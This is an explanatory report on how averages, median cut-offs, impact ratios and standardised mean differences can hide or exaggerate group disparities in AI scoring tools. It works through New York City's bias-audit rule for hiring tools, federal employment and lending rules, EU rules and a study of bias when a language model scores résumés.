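# Required summary statistics for model scores: how averages, cut-offs and ratios hide or create disparities

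## Scores, distributions and summary statistics

A summary statistic is a single number that describes many, such as an average or a percentage. Laws and disclosure rules on artificial intelligence often rely on such statistics. For example, if software scores several thousand job applicants, a regulator who wants to know whether men and women fare alike will ask for a few summary statistics, because reading the scores one at a time reveals little. The choice of statistics can decide whether a difference between groups shows up.

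Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that many people now apply for jobs through AI screeners, which can reject qualified candidates for reasons that even the employer cannot give. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US job-discrimination law. When nobody can explain an individual rejection, the pattern of rejections across groups is one of the few things an outsider can still check. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using such tools without a yearly bias audit, and it prescribes one statistic for tools that select people and another for tools that score them.

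### Scores, rankings and decisions

A score is a number on a continuous or finely graded scale, such as 0 to 100, that a model gives to a person or item. Suppose ten people apply for a job and a model gives them 31, 38, 42, 45, 47, 49, 52, 58, 63 and 75. A ranking keeps the order of these scores but not the distances between them. The top two candidates are twelve points apart and the fifth and sixth are two points apart, but each pair is one place apart in the ranking. A decision loses the order as well. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50, the candidates with 52 and 75 both get an interview, and the list of interviewees doesn't show who scored higher.

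The 50 in that example is a cut-off, the score above which someone counts as selected. The cut-off an employer applies is the operating cut-off, and it may differ from the one an auditor uses in a report.

One model can serve all these purposes, which is why regulators tend to treat its outputs together. In the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, which sets the audit method under the city's law, the term "simplified output" covers scores, tags, recommendations and rankings. However, under the federal hiring guidelines in the regulations of the EEOC (2024), evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by it.

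The difference matters when anyone compares groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that the employer selects. If 40 of 100 Hispanic women who apply get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. Each group has one selection rate once the employer has decided, but scores alone don't determine it, because it depends on the cut-off. Suppose the women among the ten applicants scored 42, 47, 49, 52 and 58, and the men scored 31, 38, 45, 63 and 75.

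| Cut-off | Women above it | Men above it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 50 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 60 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The same scores favour women at 40, favour nobody at 50 and shut women out at 60. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, put this formally. For a yes/no decision, equal outcomes for groups i and j require a single equation, that the two selection rates match. For a score, they require that

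P(score ≥ z | group i) = P(score ≥ z | group j) for every z,

where z is the cut-off. That is a separate condition for each possible cut-off, and a model can meet it at one value of z while failing it at the next.

### Describing a set of scores

A distribution describes which scores occur and how often. The usual summaries each capture one feature of it. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people, here 500 / 10 = 50. The median is the middle value, with half the people below it and half above. For the ten applicants, it is 48, midway between 47 and 49. The mean is more sensitive to extreme scores. If the best candidate had scored 95 instead of 75, the mean would have risen to 52, but the median would have stayed at 48.

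A quantile generalises the median, which is the 0.5 quantile, to any share of the scores. Nine of the ten applicants score 63 or less, so 63 is the 0.9 quantile. Employers use quantiles whenever they fix the number of places first and derive the cut-off from that number. An employer who wants the top tenth of applicants sets the cut-off at the 0.9 quantile.

The standard deviation measures spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the ten applicants the average square is 146.6 and the standard deviation is 12.1. The standard deviation is 5.3 for the women and 16.3 for the men. The men's scores therefore reach much further in both directions, which is why the table favours women at the bottom of the scale and men at the top.

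### Comparing groups

The standardised mean difference, d, is the gap between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation, which makes gaps on different scales, such as 0–100 and 1–5, comparable. The men's mean is 50.4, the women's is 49.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 12.1, so d is 0.8 / 12.1, or about 0.07. Judged by d alone, the groups seem to score alike, but an employer with a cut-off of 60 would interview no women.

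The impact ratio compares selection rates instead of means. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If 40% of Hispanic women and 55% of white men get an interview, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73. Among the ten applicants, the men's ratio is 0.60 at a cut-off of 40, both groups' ratios are 1.00 at 50, and the women's ratio is zero at 60.

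The impact ratio appeals to regulators partly because it is practical. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), an account of building audit software for the New York law, points out that the ratio needs no "true labels", meaning records of who would have done the job well. Employers rarely have those records for the people they turned away. However, equal ratios do not show that a model judges anyone's qualifications correctly, and the same paper calls the ratio "limited and misleading" as a test of fairness on its own.

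Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not the employer intended it. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

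In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to intent and so, in the office's view, push employers towards race-based decisions. The office still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed the guidelines from its own regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them too, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. A July briefing by the law firm Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), notes that existing rules bind employers until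 the rulemaking is complete and that no agency can repeal the statute behind them. New York City defines the impact ratio in its own rule, so a federal repeal would not change that calculation. Researchers such as Filippi and colleagues also use 0.8 as their benchmark, although the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

### Groups A and B

Ten applicants are too few to show how these statistics behave in a large population, so the next example uses two invented groups of equal size, A and B. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve whose shape is determined by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Group A has a mean of 50 and group B a mean of 48, and both have a standard deviation of 10. So roughly two thirds of A score between 40 and 60, and two thirds of B between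 38 and 58. Each group's median equals its mean, and the combined median is 49. The standardised mean difference is (50 − 48) / 10 = 0.2.

The two curves overlap by 92%. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the person from A would have the higher score about 56 times in 100. B's curve is A's curve moved two points lower, with the same spread. A and B are therefore simpler to compare than the men and women above, because A has the higher selection rate at every cut-off and only the size of its lead varies.

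### From a score to a published figure

Any metric reduces a distribution to one number, and Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own proposals as well as the city's. In practice, this happens in stages. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives a worked example of an employer that scores 92 men, 76 women and 15 applicants of unknown sex or race/ethnicity for "culture fit". Suppose one of the women scores 61.

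The greatest loss of detail happens before any summary statistic is calculated, when the model reduces a person's submission to a two-digit score. That score doesn't show what in the submission raised or lowered the result.

Her score of 61 then becomes part of a sample. An audit normally uses historical data, which employers collect while using the tool, and the auditor may combine records from several employers before calculating anything. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the employer may rely on test data from elsewhere, with an explanation of how it was produced. Combining records removes the link between her score and the particular job she wanted. The required calculation for scoring tools also uses only scores, so it leaves out whether she got an interview.

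The city takes its group categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report their workforce to the EEOC by sex, race and ethnicity. The categories don't include age or disability. The calculation excludes the 15 people without a known category, and the audit reports only how many there are. In the department's larger example, a résumé screener, 250 people have no known category and 2,571 do, so about 9% of everyone the tool assessed is left out. An auditor may also leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but must justify the omission and still report the category's size and rate. Group labels may become scarcer, because the EEOC intends to abolish the EEO-1 and the record-keeping parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Seyfarth notes that employers have relied on these requirements as their legal basis for collecting race and sex data from applicants.

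The auditor then finds the median score of the full sample. After that, a score matters only for which side of the median it falls on, so if the median is 55, our applicant's 61 counts as much as another woman's 95. Of the 76 women, 34 (44.7%) score above the median, as do 50 of the 92 men (54.3%). The city calls these percentages scoring rates. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the women an impact ratio of 0.82. The ratio hides how high the rates are, since rates of 4.47% and 5.43% would also give 0.82.

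Finally, the employer posts a summary on the employment section of its website, or links to one. The summary must state the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of unknowns, and each category's size, rate and impact ratio. It need not include the median score, the standard deviation or the operating cut-off. A reader who sees an impact ratio of 0.82 for women therefore cannot work out how women fare if the employer interviews only people who score above 80.

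### False reassurance and false alarm

Summarizing scores discards information, and the loss can mislead in either direction. A summary statistic gives false reassurance when it looks acceptable even though the decisions made with the scores differ sharply between groups. It raises a false alarm when it shows a disparity that does not appear in the decisions or in a larger sample. Neither term covers whether a real disparity is justified, for example by a skill that the job requires.

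Both errors occur in real hiring data. Filippi and colleagues obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and applied a cut-off of 50 on a 0–100 scale. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had an impact ratio of 0.85 at the median, above the four-fifths threshold, but 0.75 at the company's cut-off. For another model, the error was reversed. Asian candidates had an impact ratio of 0.799 at the median, just below the threshold, but 0.91 at the company's cut-off.

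Chance alone can also cause a false alarm. In the "culture fit" example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives the group a rate of 75% and an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of the three had scored just below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

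## What the rules require when a model produces scores

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) published a first draft of its audit rules for Local Law 144 on 23 September 2022, a revised draft on 23 December 2022 and the final rule in April 2023. The revised draft changed the statistic for scores. After the first round of comments, DCWP also postponed enforcement from 1 January to 15 April 2023, as JD Supra's *New York City Updates Proposed Rules* reports. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the city's online record, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

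### Which tools need an audit

An employer needs an audit only if it relies on a tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. For example, an employer needs an audit if a model's score counts for 40% of a hiring decision and an interview and a reference count for 30% each. If the score and the interview count for 50% each, it doesn't need one, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview.

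The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) objected to this test in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a collection of comments on the first draft, noting that an employer could use two models with equal weight and audit neither. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) that employers would describe every use of a model as part of a holistic judgement in which no factor dominates. DCWP kept the test but widened coverage elsewhere. The revised draft applied only to models that developers had refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and the final rule drops that condition.

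The department also tightened the definition of an independent auditor. The first draft excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. Mike Fetzer, a commenter, pointed out that a vendor could have its model audited by an employee from another team. The final rule bars anyone who works for the vendor or the employer, or has a financial interest in either. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for the original wording back, arguing that there is no universal standard for outside auditors either.

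### One calculation for selections, another for scores

The auditor compares selection rates for a tool that selects people and scoring rates for a tool that scores them. A scoring rate is the share of a demographic group that scores above the sample median. If a tool sorts people into categories, such as leadership styles, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each category.

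The word "above" matters when many people share the median score. On a scale of 1 to 5 with a median of 3, people who score 3 don't count as above the median. Filippi and colleagues write the formula with "at or above", which would include them. The two versions give nearly the same result on a finely graded scale with few ties. The rule also covers tools that produce rankings, but it prescribes no calculation for a tool that produces only a ranking.

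Both kinds of audit need results by sex, by race/ethnicity and by the two combined. DCWP's examples have 2, 7 and 14 of these categories, which means 23 impact ratios. A tool that sorts people into five leadership styles would need 115. The first draft of the rules showed the combined categories in its examples without clearly requiring them, and Holistic AI, the company where Filippi and colleagues work, asked whether they were required. The revised draft made them mandatory. Jiahao Chen, who runs an algorithm-auditing business, told DCWP that this goes further than federal standards, which don't require employers to test race and sex together. The combined categories can reveal larger disparities. In the "culture fit" example, women have an impact ratio of 0.82 and Asian applicants 0.65, but Asian women have 0.33.

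There is a reasonable argument for leaving the employer's choices out of the calculation for scores, since scores show what the model did before anyone intervened. Parity, a company that audits models, told DCWP that a manager who cares a great deal about diversity can offset the effects of a discriminatory model, and that a biased manager can produce unfair results with a fair one. But a disparity can vary with the cut-off, so the NYCLU wanted employers to match the audit's cut-off as closely as possible and to publish and explain any divergence, neither of which the final rule requires.

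### Why the city dropped the average

The first draft of the rules did not use the median. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Proposes New Rules to Clarify Law* (2022) quotes the draft's definition of the impact ratio for scores, which is the average score of a category divided by the average score of the highest-scoring category. According to National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, the auditor only had to average the scores in each category and then calculate the ratios. For groups A and B, whose means are 50 and 48, the draft would have given B an impact ratio of 0.96. Under the final rule it is 0.85, because 46% of B and 54% of A score above the combined median.

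DCWP never explained the change. Its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, which introduced the new statistic in December 2022, attributes a list of revisions to "various issues raised in the comments". The list includes the calculation for tools that score candidates but gives no reason for changing it. The final notice repeats the list. The comments are therefore the best evidence of the problems with the average.

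Holistic AI objected most directly, telling DCWP that a mean score is uninformative if the sample contains outliers or the distribution is bimodal, with scores in two separate clusters. If half of a group scores around 20 and the other half around 80, the mean is about 50, even though hardly anyone received that score. The company suggested looking at the whole distribution instead.

The median solves the problem of outliers but not of clustered scores. Holistic AI commented again in January 2023, warning that bimodal distributions could make the new metric misleading too, but DCWP adopted it anyway. If Holistic AI's earlier comment prompted the change to the median, the department addressed only its concern about outliers.

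Another likely reason is consistency with federal practice. DCWP presented its calculations in all three versions as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines, which compare selection rates. Unlike a ratio of average scores, a ratio of shares above the median has the same form as a ratio of selection rates, as if the employer had selected the top half of the sample. Nothing in the notices confirms that the department reasoned this way, but it would explain why it chose a median cut-off over the many other ways to compare two sets of scores.

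Some commenters doubted that the city should choose one statistic. Fred Oswald of Rice University listed the impact ratio as one of several reasonable measures of adverse impact. Chen recommended that the rules avoid any specific metric or threshold and require tests of statistical validity. DCWP set no threshold, as Chen recommended, but it did require specific metrics.

### Small categories

The option to leave out categories with less than 2% of the data first appeared in the final rule. In DCWP's résumé-screening example, 2% of the 2,571 applicants is about 51 people, so three of the 14 combined categories could be left out. One of them is Native American or Alaska Native women, with 17 applicants and an impact ratio of 0.789, the only ratio under 0.8 in the example. If the auditor left this category out, every remaining ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule. A reader could still calculate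 the missing ratio, because the summary must give the omitted category's selection rate, 41.2%, and the highest rate, 52.2%, appears in the same table.

The 2% limit works less well for small audits. The "culture fit" example has 168 applicants of known sex and race/ethnicity, and 2% of that is 3.4 people, so the categories with four people must stay in. The rule lets an auditor drop a category of 32 people from a large audit but not a category of four from a small one, although the rate for the four is much less reliable.

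### Pooled records and test data

An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool. In one of DCWP's examples, even an employer with three years of sufficient records may choose between an audit of those records alone and a pooled audit that includes them.

This answers a question from the Institute for Workplace Equality, an association of employers, which asked DCWP in January 2023 whether an employer with enough data could use a vendor's combined dataset. The rule sets no minimum for an employer's contribution, so a company could add 200 records to a pool of 50,000 and publish figures that mostly describe other companies' applicants. Parity had warned of a related danger in combining different jobs, where a tool's fair results for nurses can hide its bias against engineers.

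The institute's question about how much data is sufficient has no clear answer in the final rule. An employer may use test data only if there is too little historical data "to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". Statisticians call a difference between groups, such as a gap in selection rates, significant when chance alone would seldom produce it. The term doesn't apply to an audit, and DCWP specifies neither a test nor a minimum sample, so in practice the auditor has to decide how much data is enough.

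The institute also asked whether an audit could use simulated data. The rule defines test data as any audit data that is not historical, which is broad enough to include simulations. When an audit uses test data, the published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data.

### No pass mark

New York City sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33 has met the audit requirement once it publishes the figure and can keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The rule relies on disclosure, so its effect depends on whether employers publish their results and whether anyone reads them.

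Chen gave DCWP a reason not to write 0.8 into the rule. By his account, the number dates from a 1971 meeting of the California Fair Employment Practice Commission, where one camp wanted 70% and another wanted 90%. Regulators meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and courts have since held that it is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish discrimination. Readers of a published ratio will probably still compare it with 0.8, because it is the best-known benchmark.

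### Other regimes

The Uniform Guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to selection rates, so a scored test has no impact ratio under them until the employer applies a cut-off or chooses people from the ranking. They call for records for each job, whereas a New York audit covers a tool across all the jobs and employers in the sample. The guidelines' 2% threshold refers to a group's share of the local labour force or of the employer's workforce. Unlike New York's rule, the guidelines generally require an employer with a ratio below 0.8 to change the procedure or show evidence that it is valid, for example that people with higher scores do the job better.

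US lenders use two statistics to check credit models. The adverse impact ratio divides a group's approval rate by that of a fixed comparison group, usually white applicants or men. It can exceed 1, unlike New York's ratio, which always divides by the highest rate. The standardised mean difference compares average scores or prices and needs no cut-off. Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B, which implements it, prescribes these statistics or a pass mark. Reviewers often borrow the 0.8 mark from employment law. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race, so reviewers estimate it from surnames and addresses. Chen told DCWP that this practice is common.

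Colorado passed a law in 2021 that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's Division of Insurance then required life insurers to set up a governance programme and document their testing, but did not prescribe a statistic. A draft regulation that the division published in September 2023 would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity from names and locations, then compare approval rates and premiums while holding certain other factors constant. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would lead to further tests to find the variable responsible, not to a ban. These thresholds are still closer to a pass mark than anything in New York's rule.

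European rules concentrate on accuracy. The EU AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used, and Article 13 requires them to include this in the instructions they give deployers, such as employers. The provider chooses the metric, and the instructions must cover performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". A provider could therefore meet the requirement by declaring one overall accuracy figure, which would give an employer little idea of how men's and women's scores compare.

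Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. This is a kind of group comparison, with languages as the groups. The law sets no minimum accuracy.

In the United States, federal certification rules for health-record software cover predictive tools that help clinicians make decisions, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Developers must let users see how valid and how fair the predictions were in testing, but they choose which measures of validity and fairness to use.

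| Regime | Output covered | Number required | Cut-off | Pass mark | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, selecting tools | Selections and sorting into groups | Selection rate and impact ratio | The one behind the actual selections | None | The public |
| New York City, scoring tools | Scores | Scoring rate and impact ratio | Sample median | None | The public |
| Uniform Guidelines | Any employee selection procedure | Selection rate and impact ratio, by job | Operating cut-off | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | The employer, and federal agencies on request |
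| US fair-lending reviews | Credit approvals, scores and prices | None by law; adverse impact ratio and standardised mean difference in practice | Operating cut-off for the ratio, none for the mean difference | None by law; often 0.8 for the ratio | The lender and its examiners |
| Colorado draft for life insurers (2023) | Approvals and premiums | Gaps in approval rates and premiums | The insurer's actual decisions | 5 percentage points or 5%, which triggers more tests | The state regulator |
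| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Outputs of high-risk systems | Accuracy, by a metric the provider chooses | Provider's choice | None | Organisations that use the system |
| EU Digital Services Act | Automated content moderation | Indicators of accuracy and possible error rate | The platform's own | None | The public |
| US health-record software | Clinical predictions | Measures of validity and fairness | Developer's choice | None | Users of the software, such as clinicians |

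New York City's rule for scoring tools is the only one in the table that fixes the statistic and the cut-off in advance. This makes audits easier to compare, but the reported figure may be based on a cut-off the employer never uses.

### In force in December 2026

New York's rule remains in force, but the EEOC is moving to remove related federal rules. Its regulatory plan for 2026 has ten items, including a final rule to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and a separate proposal to end the related record-keeping, according to *The Big Ten*, a review of the agenda by the law firm Constangy. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, stresses that the agenda is a statement of intent and changes no law. However, the EEOC has already acted on part of it, withdrawing its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action through a final interpretive rule on 6 July 2026.

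The EEOC could also rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, the agency can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Its guidance on what counts as discrimination is interpretation, which an agency can usually revise more easily than binding regulations. The four-fifths rule stays in the EEOC's regulations until the agency completes the rescission, which had reached the White House by October 2026.

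Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file an annual EEO-1 report with demographic figures for ten job categories. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission argued that it didn't need the data to enforce the law, that the burden outweighed the benefit, and that collecting the data might even encourage discrimination. On 8 December, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reported that the commission had voted 2–1 to end the collection.

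New York City's rule defines a category as one that federal law requires employers to report on the EEO-1. Once employers no longer have to report any, the audit has no categories if the rule is read literally. A court or the department might treat the last version of the form as the standard, which would preserve the current calculations. Listing the categories in the city's own text would be a cleaner solution, but Local Law 144 contains the same federal reference, so this may require both a new rule and an amendment by the City Council.

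Federal agencies are also giving up on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the intent. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority. The Federal Trade Commission has since abandoned these cases, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In lending, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the theory from Regulation B in November 2025. Lenders can still calculate an adverse impact ratio, but federal examiners have less reason to ask for it.

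The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion goes further because it would change what workers can prove with a statistic. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes three standards that the Office of Legal Counsel wants for disparate impact cases. Employers would need to show only that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and to identify a less harmful alternative that works equally well. They would struggle to prove causation with an impact ratio from a pooled audit, since the ratio can mix several jobs and employers and reflects who applied as well as how the model scored them. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and workers can still sue under Title VII. Burrows argues that these older protections matter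 more for AI tools because Congress has passed no law that fully addresses those tools.

Colorado's governance requirements have covered life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. The EU's platform rules have applied in full since February 2024, and platforms began using a common reporting template in 2026. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools and similar systems. The US health-software disclosures took effect in January 2025, but the health department proposed abolishing them in December 2025.

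## Averages: comparing groups by their mean score

In its first draft, DCWP illustrated the ratio of average scores with invented figures for its "culture fit" tool. Women of two or more races and White men had the highest average, 86. Hispanic women had the lowest, 47, so their impact ratio was 47/86, or 0.55. Six of the 14 categories had ratios below 0.8.

If the vendor had added 100 points to every score, so that the scale ran from 100 to 200, the candidates' ranks and the gaps between their scores would be the same. However, the ratio for Hispanic women would rise to 147/186, or 0.79, and the other five low ratios would rise above 0.8, so five of the six warnings would disappear because the scale starts at a different point.

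### Why the starting point matters

The ratio of two numbers is informative only if zero means "none". Someone who earns $40,000 earns twice as much as someone who earns $20,000, and this stays true in any currency. But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68° and 50°, a ratio of 1.36. Culture fit is like temperature, since nobody can say what it would mean to have none of it.

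Groups A and B have mean scores of 50 and 48, so the ratio of B's mean to A's is 0.96. If the vendor adds 50 points to every score, the ratio becomes 98/100, or 0.98. If the vendor instead reports only how far each score exceeds 40, the ratio becomes 8/10, or 0.80. The ratio can therefore be falsely alarming or falsely reassuring. Some models produce scores that can be negative, such as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that something will happen. If one group averages 0.5 and another −0.5, the ratio is −1, which has no sensible interpretation.

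On a 0–100 scale, false reassurance is the more likely error. When both groups have the same standard deviation, the ratio of means is

1 − d × (standard deviation / mean of the higher group),

where d is the standardised mean difference. For group A the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, so the ratio is 1 − 0.2d. It reaches 0.8 only when d is 1.0, which is a very large gap. The table shows what happens if group B's mean falls while everything else stays the same.

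| Mean of B | d | Ratio of means | Ratio of shares above the combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 47 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 45 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

When the ratio of means falls to four-fifths, people in group A are already more than twice as likely as people in group B to score above the combined median. The problem is worse for a model that gives high scores. If group A's mean were 70 and the standard deviation still 10, d would have to reach 1.4 before the ratio fell that low. In the recruitment data that Filippi and colleagues studied, the ratio of means stayed above 0.8 even for groups whose ratio fell below 0.8 under the company's own cut-off.

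### Spread and extreme scores

Two groups can have much the same average and very different chances of selection, as the men and women among the ten applicants do. Filippi and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions that both have a mean of 50 but differ in spread. The ratio of means is 1.00 and d is zero. If the standard deviation is 8 in one group and 12 in the other, an employer using a cut-off of 60 selects 11% of the narrow group and 20% of the wide group, an impact ratio of 0.52. With a cut-off of 70, the employer selects 0.6% and 4.8%, and the ratio is 0.13. The narrow group does better at low cut-offs. At 40, 89% of it passes, compared with 80% of the wide group.

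One extreme score can also change the ratio. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* describes a dataset in which women average 20 and men 26, a ratio of 0.77 (the post misprints it as 0.69). Raising the best woman's score from 36 to 100 lifts the ratio to 0.84, although no other woman's score rises.

A single unusual score matters mainly in small categories. Adding 64 points to one score raises the average of 1,000 people by 0.064 points, but the average of four people by 16. An audit with 14 combined categories often has some that small. Under the draft rule, an unusually high average in one of them would also have become the denominator in every other group's ratio.

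### The standardised mean difference

The standardised mean difference (d) does not depend on the scale of the scores. If a vendor multiplies every score by the same number, the standard deviation and the gap between the means grow by the same factor, so d stays the same. If the vendor adds a constant, neither changes. Suppose groups A and B move to a scale of 300 to 850, the usual range of US credit scores. Their means become 575 and 564, and the ratio of means rises from 0.96 to 0.98. The standard deviation becomes 55, so d is 11/55, which is still 0.2.

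Some analysts calculate the standard deviation within each group, and others calculate it for everyone together, which includes the gap between the groups and therefore gives a larger figure. The choice hardly matters for A and B, but if B's mean were 40, d would be 1.0 by the first method and 0.89 by the second. The result also depends on who applies. If a lender starts to attract more varied applicants, d can fall even though the gap in points is the same.

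### Prices and credit scores

Some of the most detailed public evidence on d in lending comes from Upstart, a US platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned that Upstart's use of applicants' education data would disadvantage borrowers of color. In December 2020 they and Upstart agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model as an independent monitor.

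Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or repay early. The platform converts these predictions into an interest rate, then approves or rejects the application. Relman Colfax used the adverse impact ratio for approvals and d for interest rates. The firm also considers d suitable for scores that a lender combines with other factors, because such scores don't determine a decision by themselves.

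The monitor treated a price gap as large enough to matter if d was above 0.30, and an approval gap if the ratio was below 0.90. The gap also had to be statistically significant. According to Relman Colfax, many lenders use the same thresholds in their internal reviews. The monitor chose 0.90 over the four-fifths rule partly because developers can adjust a credit model and measure the effect more easily than an employer can with a typical hiring test.

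The two statistics led to different conclusions. In data from the first quarter of 2021, Black, Hispanic and female applicants had higher predicted default risk and higher interest rates on average, but every d was below 0.30. But the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that in data from the third quarter, the d for Black applicants' risk scores crossed the 0.30 threshold.

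The difference mattered in practice because the monitor looked for a less discriminatory model only if prices or approvals failed the test. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), confirms that no price gap ever crossed the threshold, so a review of average prices alone would not have led to a search. The approval ratio did lead to one, and the monitor found an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. Upstart had already updated its model by then, and the two sides later failed to agree on how to judge whether a replacement performs well enough.

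The statistics disagree partly because of the thresholds. Suppose two groups' credit scores are normally distributed with equal spread and d is 0.30, the largest gap the monitor's threshold allows. The approval ratio then depends on how strict the lender is.

| Comparison group approved | Other group approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 0.96 |
| 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
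| 20% | 13% | 0.63 |

The two thresholds agree only if the lender approves about 84% of the comparison group. A stricter lender can pass the test for d and fail the test for approvals by a wide margin. Relman Colfax notes that, among banks using the same model, one with a low maximum interest rate may reject more applicants, which increases the gap in approvals, while one with a high maximum may approve those applicants at higher prices, which increases the gap in prices.

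The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. They may soon have to decide, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

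### What the standardised difference misses

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the scale but not for the shape of the distributions. In another of Filippi and colleagues' examples, half of each group scores around 30. The other half scores around 70 in one group and around 80 in the other. If the upper scores are tightly clustered, d is about 0.21, almost the same as for groups A and B, so an auditor who saw only d could not tell the two cases apart. But a cut-off of 75 would select half of one group and nobody from the other, compared with less than 1% of either A or B.

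Conversely, a lender that approves 99% of applicants may have a noticeable d but almost no difference in approval rates between groups, because nearly everyone scores above the cut-off.

### Language models that score résumés

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a very small gap in average scores affects who is selected. The researchers generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and gave each résumé a name that suggested the applicant's race and gender. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Because the qualifications were random, any consistent gap between groups had to come from the names.

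Compared with white men with otherwise similar résumés, Black women scored 0.379 points higher on average, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. The researchers then assumed that an employer would hire everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the sample. Under that rule, Black women would have been 1.7 percentage points more likely than white men to be hired, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

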